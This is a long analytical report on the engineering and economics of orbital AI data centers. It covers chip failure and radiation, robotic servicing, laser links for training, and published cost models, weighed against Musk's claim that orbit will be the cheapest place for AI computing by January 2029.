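Few companies publish failure rates for AI chips, but Meta has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the faults that interrupted the training of a language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, there were 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their attached memory. That rate is equivalent to about nine such faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so the share that needed replacing was lower.

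In his August 2026 study of operations and maintenance, Turyshev assumes that 12% of a satellite's 5 kW computer modules fail each year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026), so a module could hold about five of them and their supporting hardware. At Meta's rate, 100 such modules would have about 45 faults a year, nearly four times as many as Turyshev assumes, though a module can often keep working with one chip missing. His rate is a design assumption, because nobody has run enough of this hardware in orbit to measure it, and he says it could be wrong by a factor of two to four.

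If nobody repairs the satellite, failures raise the cost of each computation by this factor:

λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the yearly failure rate and T is the satellite's life in years. At 12% a year, 55% of the modules still work after five years, and the average over that period is 75%. Each computation costs a third more than if every module had survived, partly because some of the panels and radiators go unused. A ground operator with the same failure rate would have to buy replacement modules, but could keep the building and its power supply fully used.

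### What radiation adds

Energetic particles gradually degrade a chip's transistors, and a single particle can flip a stored bit or, less often, destroy a component. Satellite builders traditionally use radiation-hardened chips, but van Berkel rules these out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. Orbital data centers would have to use ordinary AI chips or close variants, such as the module for space that Nvidia announced in March 2026.

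Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* reports a test of how well an ordinary AI chip, the company's own Trillium TPU, withstands radiation from a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, such a chip would absorb about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) over five years in a sun-synchronous orbit. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it showed irregularities only after about 2,000 rad, nearly three times that dose.

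Gradual damage therefore seems unlikely to make a well-shielded chip fail within five years, at least for this model. The shielding would also add little mass. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing a box the size of an ordinary server rack would take about 250 kg, or 2.5 kg per kilowatt on a 100 kW satellite.

Sudden errors are a bigger problem for training than for inference. Error-correcting memory repairs most flipped bits, but some produce a wrong result without warning. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) describes the rate of these silent errors in Google's chip as acceptable for inference and an open issue for training. A silent error during inference usually spoils one answer, but during training chips constantly combine their results, so one chip's error can spread to the whole model.

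Errors that do raise an alarm also cost more in training, because one failed chip can stop all the others. The operator regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one. Turyshev gives a standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save ÷ failure rate)

Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds, or about one every three hours. If saving the run's progress takes one minute, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10% of its time to saving and repeating work. Four times as many interruptions in orbit would double that loss to about 20%.

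### Repairs without a technician

In a ground data center, a technician replaces a server by pulling a few cables and sliding in a new one (Tomaswick, 2026, *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*). In orbit, a robot has to do this, and Turyshev allows 1 to 1.5 hours for each computer module. Software first moves the module's work elsewhere and cuts its power. The robot must then wait for the circuits to discharge before it swaps the module and tests the new one, because the stored energy could damage the connector or the robot's gripper.

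Robotic servicing works only on satellites whose builders planned for it, with standard connectors, valves that isolate each module, and a stock of spares. BCG puts it at level 4 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and expects it to take more than ten years to reach level 9. BCG says servicing could make satellites last two to three times as long, but too few customers need it yet to attract much investment. Using astronauts instead would be too expensive at small scale, since housing four to six technicians in orbit would cost $0.5–1.5 billion a year, according to Tomaswick.

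Satellites that SpaceX launches before 2029 will therefore almost certainly have to operate without repairs. Supporters of orbital computing reply that spare capacity can substitute for repairs. Microsoft's Project Natick offers some precedent, having run a sealed undersea data center for at least 26 months without maintenance, according to *Computing at Sea* (2026). But seawater cooled Natick and shielded it from radiation.

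Spare modules are light because each can use the power and cooling of the module it replaces. At Turyshev's failure rate, keeping 100 modules running for five years takes about 60 spares, which add only 3 kg per kilowatt. Launching them at Musk's price would cost about $660 per kilowatt, but at van Berkel's hardware prices, the spares themselves would cost $7,200–12,000 per kilowatt. An operator on the ground can buy replacements as needed, often at a lower price, and send broken modules back for repair. Many orbital operators would probably save money by letting capacity decline rather than buying spares.

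Spare satellites are more useful. In Turyshev's example, a 1 MW cluster loses one of its ten satellites every five years. Waiting 180 days for a replacement from Earth reduces the cluster's average capacity by 1%. A spare already in orbit that can take over within a day cuts that loss to about 0.005%.

Nobody yet knows how often whole data center satellites will fail. Turyshev wants no more than 1–3% of them to be lost each year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 satellite-years without a loss, such as 100 satellites working for three years. Starcloud-1, which carried an H100 into orbit in November 2025, cannot provide such evidence because it is one satellite with an expected working life of about 11 months, according to Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?*

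### Replacing modules or whole satellites

Even a chip that never fails becomes outdated. Epoch AI found that chip efficiency has been improving by 40% a year. If that continues, a new chip will do more than five times as much work per watt as one five years older. A satellite's solar panels set a fixed limit on its power, so replacing five-year-old chips would let it do that much more computing with the same panels and radiators. This is the main reason to design satellites with replaceable computers.

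Turyshev calculates what that would take for 1 MW of computing. His cluster has ten working satellites with 200 computer modules, one spare satellite, and a few robots. Each year the robots would carry out about 400 operations:

| Work in one year, per megawatt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing parts that fail | 70 operations |
| Planned replacement of parts, including 50 computer modules | 323–349 operations |
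| Working time for robots | 560–700 hours |
| Cargo from Earth | 5.3–9.0 tons |

At the same rates, 1 GW would require about 400,000 operations and 5,300–9,000 tons of cargo a year. The robots, spares and extra connectors raise the weight of the first megawatt from 40–59 tons to roughly 50–75 tons.

Replacing only the computer modules every four years takes 1.25 tons of cargo a year per megawatt, while replacing whole 5-ton satellites takes 12.5 tons. But this tenfold saving covers only the planned computer upgrades, and storage, pumps, power converters, packaging and lost satellites account for most of the cargo. Simpler satellites that weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, are never repaired and burn up after five years need 8 tons of replacements a year per megawatt, which is within Turyshev's range for the serviced cluster. If satellites are that light, servicing may save little or no cargo.

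In *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, Tomaswick (2026) reports that Turyshev later compared the costs of replacing modules and replacing whole satellites. Replacing modules reduced cargo mass by 43% but lowered the cost of each completed computation by only 10%, because the operator has to buy new processors and memory either way. When the operator replaced the processors but kept older memory and networking hardware, the new chips had to wait for data. The system did 17% less computing than with complete new computers, and its costs were 15% higher.

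Tomaswick also reports that maintaining 1 GW would take about 12,000 tons of cargo a year, a third more than the upper end of the August range. At 100 tons per flight, that is 120 Starship launches a year, compared with 11 at SpaceX's best pace so far. The chips would still cost more than the transport. Replacing 1 GW of computing hardware every four years costs $3–5 billion a year at van Berkel's prices, while launching 12,000 tons a year costs $1.2 billion at $100 per kilogram.

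Chip failures matter less on disposable satellites when chips become outdated quickly, because a chip that fails late in its life is already worth less. Turyshev accounts for this by adding the yearly rate at which chips fall behind new ones to the formula for failures. If new chips become 40% more efficient each year, a 12% yearly failure rate raises the cost of each computation by 23% over five years, compared with 33% if obsolescence is ignored.

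Burning up old satellites also harms the environment, and operators don't pay for the damage. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US agency NOAA in which 10,000 tons of satellites reenter the atmosphere each year. In the simulation, the resulting aluminum oxide particles changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and affected the ozone layer. One gigawatt of disposable satellites at 40 kg per kilowatt would add 8,000 tons a year, close to the simulated amount.

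### Why training needs so much communication

To train a large model, an operator divides the training text among thousands of groups of chips. In van Berkel's example, each of 8,000 racks holds a full copy of a trillion-parameter model. Each rack processes its share of the text and calculates how each parameter should change. The racks then average their results so that the copies stay identical, and start the next step. They are mostly idle while they wait for the average.

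Van Berkel judges whether a network can keep up by its bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data per second that can pass from one half of the racks to the other when they are divided equally. This matters because the average has to include results from both halves.

A ground data center achieves a very high bisection bandwidth with several layers of switches and huge numbers of cables, so that any rack can reach any other in a few steps. A satellite can point only a few lasers at its neighbors, and data for distant satellites has to pass through many others on the way. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites arranged in a flat grid or a cube, using the speed of Starlink's existing lasers:

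| | Racks on the ground | Satellites in a flat grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each rack or satellite | 72 | 4 | 6 |
| Speed of each link (gigabytes per second) | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Bisection bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Delay across the network (microseconds) | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

He estimates that the chips perform about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses between the halves. On the ground, the 8,000 racks perform about 2 × 10²¹ useful calculations per second, so they need roughly 4,000 terabytes per second of bisection bandwidth. Cables provide seven times that. The cube of satellites provides 0.25% of the bandwidth needed, and the flat grid 0.06%. Training would therefore run hundreds of times slower in orbit with the same number of expensive chips.

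### Faster lasers and closer satellites

Google proposes flying 81 satellites close together, within a radius of 1 km, so that the laser links between them can carry up to 10 terabits per second, 100 times as fast as Starlink's. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at a tenth of the distance a receiver catches about 100 times as much light and can handle far more data. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction, according to Google Research.

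Van Berkel's result also depends on how much text the racks process before they average their results. He assumes one million tokens, but Meta used up to 16 million in training Llama 3. Larger batches mean more computing for each exchange of data. The table applies his method to both changes and shows the highest training speed the network would allow, compared with the ground:

| Laser speed | Tokens per step | Flat grid | Cube |
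|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 terabits per second | 1 million | 0.06% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 terabits per second | 16 million | 0.9% | 4% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1 million | 6% | 25% |
| 10 terabits per second | 16 million | 90% | 100% |

With both improvements, bisection bandwidth would hardly limit training, so it is a less fundamental obstacle than van Berkel's main result suggests. The figures in the last row are still optimistic, though. Common methods of averaging on such networks send the data across the middle of the network more than once, and each hop between satellites adds delay. Nobody has flown laser links with such high data rates. The constellation would also need 32,000 to 48,000 precisely aimed beams between satellites a few hundred meters apart. At that spacing, debris from one collision could destroy many neighboring satellites.

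Larger satellites would not help much. Making each one eight times as powerful reduces the cube from 8,000 satellites to 1,000, but cuts the number of links across its middle by three-quarters. Van Berkel suggests adding satellites that carry only switches, so that the fleet could copy the layered network of a ground data center. He sees no obvious alternative to constant averaging. However, in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used their DiLoCo method to show that eight groups of chips could train a small language model well while exchanging 500 times less data. That result does not establish whether such methods can match ordinary training for the largest models.

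Van Berkel concludes that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit within two to three years is "not credible", and that even ten years looks optimistic. His conclusion about two to three years seems right, even if his estimate of the slowdown is too high. The largest training runs already use tens of megawatts, and their power use more than doubles each year. If each of Google's 81 satellites had 100 kW of computing power, the cluster would have about 8 MW, less than those runs already use.

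### Inference on a single satellite

Inference avoids most of this problem because answering a question takes far fewer chips. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can run several copies of a trillion-parameter model, and he expects that more efficient chips will let a single satellite do the work. Response speed would then depend mainly on how fast the chips can read their own memory. Slow links between satellites would hardly matter, and the satellites would not need to fly in formation.

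Current hardware does not quite fit the power budget of a Starlink V3 satellite. A modern Nvidia rack is rated at 140 kW, according to *AsterMind V1*, which is more than even van Berkel's high estimate for the satellite. An operator could use a smaller model or wait for better chips.

Operators could also divide inference among several satellites, as they commonly do among servers on the ground. One group of chips processes the prompt and another generates the answer, so the operator can match each group to its task. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) examines which ways of dividing the work laser links could support. Separating these two stages means sending a block of intermediate results once per request. Splitting the model's layers means exchanging data for every new token, which requires much faster and shorter links. Running the whole model on one satellite avoids both transfers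 but loses some of the efficiency of matching chips to tasks.

Supporters of orbital data centers can point out that inference is a growing share of AI computing. Van Berkel cites a forecast that the training capacity added worldwide will grow by 22% a year. Ostrovsky estimates that data centers' total power needs roughly double each year. If both are right, most new capacity will go to inference, so orbital data centers could serve a large market without training any models.

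### Traffic to the ground

The capacity of the link between a satellite and the ground limits what the satellite can do for users. Tomaswick reports that Turyshev's later study allows 2 gigabits per second of continuous traffic to the ground for each megawatt of computing. Tomaswick concludes that orbital data centers won't answer users' requests anytime soon without far better ground stations.

That is too pessimistic for text. If a token takes four bytes, 2 gigabits per second can carry about 60 million tokens per second. One megawatt could power about 1,400 H100s, so each chip would have to generate more than 40,000 tokens per second to fill the link, far more than one chip can with a large model. Addressing and error checks add to the traffic, but an operator can reduce this overhead by bundling many tokens together. Video is much harder, because at 5 megabits per second for each viewer,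 the same link could serve only 400 people.

Training could also strain the link. Tomaswick gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose checkpoints are about a terabyte each. Sending one to the ground every hour requires about 2.5 gigabits per second, slightly more than the allowance for one megawatt. Tomaswick gives nearly the same rate, 149 gigabits per minute, but wrongly describes it as more than seven times the allowance. The operator could instead store checkpoints on other satellites and send only the finished model to Earth.

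NASA has demonstrated a laser link to the ground at 200 gigabits per second, according to Lux Research. By Turyshev's allowance, that is enough for 100 MW, so one gigawatt would need ten such links working at all times. Clouds block lasers, and a satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station within minutes, so the operator would need many more than ten stations, spread across regions with different weather. Radio gets through clouds but carries less data.

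### Which work suits orbit first

The best early use of orbital data centers is processing data that satellites have already collected. According to *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), an imaging satellite can produce 1–2 terabytes a day, but its radio sends only 220 megabits per second during short passes over a ground station. Sending one terabyte at that speed takes about ten hours. A computer in orbit could discard cloudy images, find ships or fires in the others, and send down a short list within minutes. Turyshev thinks such processing can be worthwhile even if it costs more than on Earth, because it reduces the amount of data sent down.

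According to *StarMind* (2026), a paper on orbital computing, work suits orbit if its inputs are large and already in orbit, its outputs are short, and its computers need little coordination. Text inference for users on the ground meets the last two conditions. Tasks that can wait, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, are easier still, because a cloudy ground station or a failed satellite only delays them. Training the largest models is least suited to orbit.

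Processing satellite data would need far less computing capacity than Musk has in mind. In simulations from *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers*, marking the objects in one satellite image adds about 1.5 watt-hours to the energy use of a large orbital computer. At that rate, one 100 kW satellite could process about a million images a day. To use even one gigawatt, SpaceX would have to win inference work that ground data centers can also do, and compete with them on price.

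## What "lowest-cost" means and what full comparisons find

Published estimates of an orbital data center's cost range from 4% less than a ground facility's to 100 times as much. They vary partly because analysts disagree about satellites and partly because they measure different things.

### Three ways to measure cost

The simplest measure is infrastructure cost per kilowatt of IT power. It covers the building, power equipment and cooling for a data center on the ground, or the satellite and its launch for one in orbit. It leaves out the chips, because an operator has to buy them in either place. Turyshev mainly used this measure in his spring 2026 paper on spacecraft constraints.

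Yearly cost per kilowatt also accounts for how long the equipment lasts and what it costs to run:

yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs

Here r is the interest rate and n is the equipment's life in years. At 8% interest, a building that lasts 20 years costs about 10% of its price each year, while a satellite that lasts five years costs 25%. If the two cost the same to buy, the satellite is about two and a half times as expensive per year.

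Cost per completed computation is the yearly cost divided by the work the chips finish, so failed satellites and idle chips raise it. This measure fits Musk's claim best because users pay for answers rather than power capacity. It is also the hardest measure to estimate for orbital data centers.

The comparison depends heavily on how cost is measured. At today's prices, infrastructure costs about $75,000 per kilowatt in orbit and $17,000 on the ground, according to *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) by the market research firm Futurum Group. The table below adds chips at $16,000 per kilowatt, the middle of van Berkel's range, and assumes that chips and satellites last five years and buildings last 20. It also assumes running costs of $900 per kilowatt a year on the ground and zero in orbit.

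| Measure | Orbit | Ground | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, per kW | $75,000 | $17,000 | 4.4 |
| Infrastructure and chips, per kW | $91,000 | $33,000 | 2.8 |
| Yearly cost with chips, per kW | $22,800 | $6,600 | 3.4 |
| The same, if a tenth of the orbital capacity fails each year | $29,000 | $6,600 | 4.4 |

Including the cost of the chips makes orbit look better against data centers on the ground, because it adds the same amount to both totals, but accounting for the satellites' short life and failures makes orbit look worse.

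Most estimates of today's cost are close to this range. BCG expects an orbital data center to cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground. The newsletter Macro Notes cites a ratio of 3.2 from Varda, which manufactures materials in orbit. It also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that an hour of computing on one GPU costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, a ratio of 3.6. However, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said that orbit could cost up to 100 times as much, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*.

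### Where the money goes on the ground

Free sunlight can save only what a ground data center spends on power. The next table estimates the cost per kilowatt using the midpoints of van Berkel's cost ranges. It assumes 8% interest and a life of five years for computing equipment and 20 years for everything else.

| Item | Purchase price per kW | Yearly cost per kW | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
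| Chips, servers and networking | $17,500 | $4,380 | 50% |
| Electrical equipment | $16,000 | $1,630 | 19% |
| Land, buildings and water supply | $10,250 | $1,040 | 12% |
| Cooling equipment | $7,500 | $760 | 9% |
| Electricity | – | $600 | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | – | $300 | 3% |
| Total | $51,250 | $8,720 | 100% |

Electricity is only about 7% of the total cost, so even free power would barely change the price of computing. Orbit would also remove the need for a substation, backup generators, a cooling plant and a building. Together with electricity, these cost about $4,000 per kilowatt each year, so an orbital operator could spend about that much on satellites, launches and data links and still match the cost of computing on the ground.

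Van Berkel's price for computing hardware is lower than some others. *Orbital AI Data Centers*, an unsigned model published online, assumes $32,500 per kilowatt for GPUs alone. In that model, chips account for about 74% of the total cost on the ground and energy for about 8%. The two breakdowns differ on chips, but electricity is a minor expense in both.

Chips cost so much that getting less work out of them can easily cancel the savings on power. If chips in orbit complete 12% less work over their lives than chips on the ground, the extra cost per computation equals the entire electricity bill. Losing 10% of satellites each year would raise the cost of computing hardware by about $1,200 a year per kilowatt, twice what the electricity costs. If operators meet Turyshev's target of losing 1–3% a year, the increase is $110–340, and they keep most of the saving.

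### Turyshev's break-even condition

Turyshev's spring paper sets a limit on what an orbital data center may cost. Its infrastructure matches the ground if:

(launch cost per kg + build cost per kg) × kg per kW + data links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW

Build cost covers materials, assembly, testing and a share of the development expenses. For the ground, Turyshev uses $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region, the type of cooling and how much backup equipment the operator wants. If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and links and operations cost nothing, building and launching it must cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram to match the ground cost. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

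Other estimates of the ground cost mostly fall within his range. The property firm JLL forecasts an average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, according to New Space Economy, though this excludes land, computers and much of the AI-specific equipment. The last column below shows how much is left to build the satellite if launch costs $220 per kilogram, the figure Musk gave at Davos.

| Estimate of ground infrastructure | Cost per kW | Launch and build allowance per kg | Left for building at $220 launch |
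|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev, low | $10,000 | $250 | $30 |
| JLL, incomplete | $11,300 | $280 | $60 |
| Futurum Group | $17,000 | $425 | $205 |
| Van Berkel, middle of his ranges | $33,750 | $840 | $620 |
| Turyshev, high | $40,000 | $1,000 | $780 |

At the low end, the satellite would have to cost less per kilogram than its own solar panels. Parrack and Moorhouse's price for panels like Starlink's works out to about $68 per kilogram.

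This condition leaves out orbit's main advantage, free electricity, and one of its main disadvantages, the satellite's short life. Turyshev counts both separately, as parts of the yearly cost. If ground power costs $600 a year per kilowatt, and satellites last five years while buildings last 20, the allowance shrinks from $250–1,000 to about $160–470 per kilogram, because the shorter life costs the operator more than the free electricity saves. Musk's launch price alone would exceed the low end of the new range.

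Data links reduce the allowance further, by $25 per kilogram for every $1,000 per kilowatt that an operator spends on links and operations. Turyshev estimates that a ground station for laser links costs $5–50 million, plus 5–15% of that each year to run. Thirty stations at the highest price would cost $1.5 billion. Spread over 1 GW, that is $1,500 per kilowatt, which lowers the allowance by about $38 per kilogram.

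Work that moves a lot of data can cost far more. In one of Turyshev's examples, an orbital data center exchanges 15 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing, and its own network of ground stations costs $10,000 per kilowatt, which would use up the entire low-end allowance. Buying capacity from another satellite network would be cheaper only if it cost less than about one cent per gigabyte. Generating text moves much less data, about 0.02 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour if each H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second.

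### The later result: 19–29% more at $100 per kilogram

Turyshev has since compared total costs and found that orbit remains more expensive even if launch becomes very cheap. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram and current electricity prices, an orbital data center would cost 19–29% more than one on the ground, according to Tomaswick's November 2026 report on the work. The two would cost the same only if a kilowatt-hour on the ground cost about 25 cents. Data centers in states such as Texas pay less than a third of that. A data center on the ground would be cheaper even in California, where industrial users pay around 21 cents.

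Electricity has to become so expensive because it is a small part of the total cost. Van Berkel's figure of $0.6 billion a year for 1 GW works out to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Raising that price to 25 cents in the breakdown above increases the total cost of ground-based computing by 18%, almost exactly the lower end of Turyshev's gap.

Musk could object that a US average has little relevance to a company that cannot get a grid connection. Futurum Group expects orbit to match off-grid sites on cost first, while sites on the grid remain cheaper for most workloads. It still considers orbital deployment economically justified for about a third of the $3 trillion it expects companies to spend on AI computing by 2030. That third includes projects that would wait years for a grid connection and governments that want their own computing but lack power. Orbit can be justified for these customers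 without being the cheapest option.

### The cost of building the satellite

At today's prices, the satellite alone may cost at least as much as the ground infrastructure it replaces. Futurum Group attributes most of the $58,000 gap per kilowatt between orbit and ground to the rocket. If the rocket accounts for more than half of the gap but not all of it, the satellite itself costs between $17,000 and $46,000 per kilowatt, or about $425–1,150 per kilogram if it weighs 40 kg per kilowatt. Even free launch would then at best lower the cost of orbit to that of ground infrastructure.

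BCG's forecast also suggests that the satellite will become a larger cost problem than launch. BCG estimates that launching 1 GW costs roughly $30 billion at today's $1,500 per kilogram, which implies a weight of 20 kg per kilowatt. It expects launch prices to fall to perhaps $100 per kilogram, which would cut the cost to $2 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. Yet it expects orbit to cost about 1.5 times as much as the ground over the next decade. With ground infrastructure at $17,000 per kilowatt, a 50% premium is at least $8,500, more than four times the reduced launch cost, so further cuts in launch prices would help only a little.

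SpaceX may be able to build satellites for much less than its rivals, because it already mass-produces Starlinks and makes many of the parts itself. Anyone who knows SpaceX's real costs can use them in Turyshev's formula in place of his. But SpaceX hasn't published a build cost for its data center satellites, so outsiders have to guess the number that matters most after the launch price.

### What the published models find

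Google published one of the first cost studies in November 2025. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about as much as electricity, but at $3,600 per kilogram it would cost about $14,700 per kilowatt each year. According to Mogensen, Google's team estimates that the launch price must fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035 for the plan to make sense.

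Google updated the study in June 2026 and now ties the launch price to the total mass that Starship launches. It expects about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for a decade, to bring the price below $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), a commentary on the update, says the price might fall only to $300 per kilogram if Starship launches about 70% less mass. It also notes that Google does not claim orbital data centers will be cheaper than those on the ground.

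The European Space Policy Institute and the Technical University of Munich have also published a cost analysis of gigawatt-scale orbital data centers, which Turyshev lists among the studies that preceded his.

Parrack and Moorhouse are more optimistic than most independent analysts. They expect orbital data centers to compete with present-day ground data centers within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule. In their scenarios for a 1 GW facility, that requires a launch cost near $100 per kilogram and modestly lighter hardware, and orbit might save money at $50 per kilogram. They allow for roughly 38% more non-chip equipment, such as panels, racks and cooling, to make up for failed chips. They don't expect orbit to host a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

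SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the total cost of owning data centers in orbit to match the cost on the ground until the late 2030s (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, *To Boldly Go*, 2026). According to Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026), the firm estimates that orbit costs about four times as much today and could cost only about 30% more by the early 2030s. It adds that orbit could become necessary sooner if demand soars and regulation blocks construction on the ground.

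Morgan Stanley reportedly expects parity by 2031, when SpaceX's orbital computing would cost $6.50 per watt a year, compared with $6.80 for ground data centers that use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures come from an unsigned web summary, *SpaceX Orbital AI Computing to Undercut Nvidia Ground Solutions by 2031*, so they are weaker evidence than a published model. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX’s $3.3 Trillion Revenue Forecast Depends on Creating New Markets* (2026) confirms that the bank published research on SpaceX in July. The bank forecast $3.3 trillion of revenue for SpaceX in 2040 and warned that this depends on several unproven technologies.

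The reported gap between $6.50 and $6.80, or $300 a year per kilowatt, is small enough that a minor error could reverse it. For a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and lasts five years, a launch price $30 per kilogram higher would eliminate it. The comparison is also per watt, so it does not show how much computing each watt provides. Blackwell chips date from 2024, and if efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, ground operators in 2031 will have much more efficient ones. NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* criticizes the bank's 142-page report for inconsistent assumptions about the mass, payload and capital cost of orbital computing.

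The startup Starcloud has the earliest date apart from Musk's. According to Sacra's *SpaceX could capture orbital compute*, Starcloud's wider competitiveness depends on launch costs falling to about $500 per kilogram around 2028 or 2029.

| Model | Assumptions about orbit | Compared with | Result | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | About $500/kg | Ground data centers | Competitive | 2028–2029 |
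| Parrack and Moorhouse | About $100/kg, lighter hardware, 5 years | 1 GW ground facility | About equal | 2029–2031 |
| Morgan Stanley, as reported | SpaceX satellites with up to 150 kW | Blackwell data centers at $6.80 per watt a year | 4% cheaper | 2031 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200/kg, 20 kg/kW, 5 years, launch cost only | Electricity at $570–3,000 per kW a year | Launch costs about as much as electricity | Mid-2030s, for launch against electricity |
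| Nishball and colleagues | Full cost of ownership | $2.37 per GPU-hour | 3.6 times as much now, 30% more by the early 2030s | Late 2030s |
| BCG | $1,500/kg now, perhaps $100 later, 20 kg/kW | Ground data centers | 2.5–3 times as much now, 1.5 times over the next decade | None |
| *Orbital AI Data Centers* | 24.6 kg/kW | Ground facility with GPUs at $32,500 per kW | 50% more at best, around 2035 | None by 2040 |
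| Turyshev's later study | $100/kg, new computers every 4 years | Ground data centers at current power prices | 19–29% more | Only if power costs about 25 cents/kWh |
| Turyshev's spring paper | 40 kg/kW | Infrastructure at $10,000–40,000 per kW | Launch and build must cost $250–1,000/kg together | No date |
| Van Berkel | $200/kg, 10 kg/kW, 5 years, no build cost | $35–60 billion per GW, with chips | Launch is affordable, and inference may be feasible | No date |

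Bain & Company, another consultancy, expects that orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. That forecast is about growth and doesn't imply that they will be the cheapest. Bain expects the launch cost per unit of computing to fall by up to 80% by 2035, while BCG's drop from $1,500 to $100 per kilogram would be 93%.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ more in which other costs they include than in the future launch price they use. Turyshev, BCG, and Parrack and Moorhouse all consider a price of about $100 per kilogram, yet their results range from orbital data centers costing about the same as those on the ground to costing 50% more. Van Berkel calls launch affordable at twice that price, but he uses Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt and leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

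A worked example shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. Suppose launch costs $220 per kilogram, Musk's figure, and building the satellite costs another $250 per kilogram, which is optimistic given Futurum's figures. The satellite lasts five years. The ground facility's infrastructure costs $20,000 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years, and its electricity costs $600 per kilowatt each year. Both operators pay 8% interest and buy the same chips.

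Infrastructure and power on the ground then cost about $2,640 a year per kilowatt. A satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt costs $18,800 per kilowatt to build and launch, or about $4,710 a year, so the ground is much cheaper. If the satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt and nothing else changes, it costs $4,700 per kilowatt, or about $1,180 a year, which is less than half the cost on the ground.

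Orbital data centers are cheaper than ground-based ones only if the satellites weigh less than about 22 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel's figures put Starlink V3 at about 25 kg per kilowatt, close enough that a small change in assumptions could make either option cheaper. Parrack and Moorhouse's figures imply 50 kg per kilowatt, which would make orbit clearly more expensive.

Changing other assumptions can also change the result. The 40 kg satellite would match the ground on cost if it lasted 11 years instead of five, although its chips would be far out of date by then. The 10 kg satellite would lose its cost advantage if building it cost $1,000 per kilogram instead of $250. The example also assumes that every satellite works for its full five years, which favors orbit.

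The choice of ground site also matters. Parrack and Moorhouse's off-grid plant without gas costs about $20,300 per kilowatt, mostly for batteries. Adding $20,000 of other infrastructure brings the ground cost to the top of Turyshev's range and doubles the allowance for a 40 kg satellite from $500 to about $1,000 per kilogram. But Musk's claim is about the "lowest cost place", so orbit should be compared with a cheap site on the grid or one with its own gas plant.

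### Interested parties and the January 2029 date

The earliest dates come from companies that sell orbital computing or plan to. Musk controls SpaceX, and Starcloud needs investors and customers for its satellites. The next date from a named company is Morgan Stanley's. It is an investment bank, and such banks earn fees from companies like SpaceX and from people who trade their shares. Google has interests on both sides because it is preparing an orbital test and building data centers on the ground. In its study, Google gives a later date than Starcloud does and makes a narrower claim.

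SemiAnalysis, Futurum, BCG and Bain sell research or advice, so they gain from interest in the subject whatever the answer. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and van Berkel, who works at a Dutch university, don't appear to profit from a particular result, and they are among the more skeptical. Parrack and Moorhouse are the main exception to this pattern. They have no satellites to sell but still consider parity possible within a few years.

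Of these forecasts, only Starcloud's has parity arriving by January 2029, and only at the early end of its range. That forecast depends on a launch cost of about $500 per kilogram, more than twice what Musk expects. At that price, launching a 40 kg satellite costs $20,000 per kilowatt, the same as the ground infrastructure in the example above, before the cost of building the satellite. Starcloud would therefore need a much lighter design or customers whose alternative on the ground is unusually expensive.

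Of the independent forecasts, Parrack and Moorhouse's comes closest to Musk's claim. If Starship stays on schedule, they expect orbital data centers to become competitive, but not the cheapest option, three years after the forecast's publication at the earliest. That would be May 2029, four months after Musk's deadline.

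## Whether it can happen by January 2029

Most outside analysts expect orbital computing to match the cost of computing on the ground only after Musk's deadline, but SpaceX could prove them wrong by building faster or more cheaply than they assume. On 5 December 2026, with a little over 25 months left, SpaceX had a license, a design for a data center satellite and a computer to go inside it, but no such satellite in orbit.

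### How the date has moved

Musk's forecast in November 2025 was less ambitious than the one he gave at Davos. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November, he said solar-powered satellites would be the cheapest way to run AI in perhaps four or five years. In December he wrote on X that it would take less than three years.

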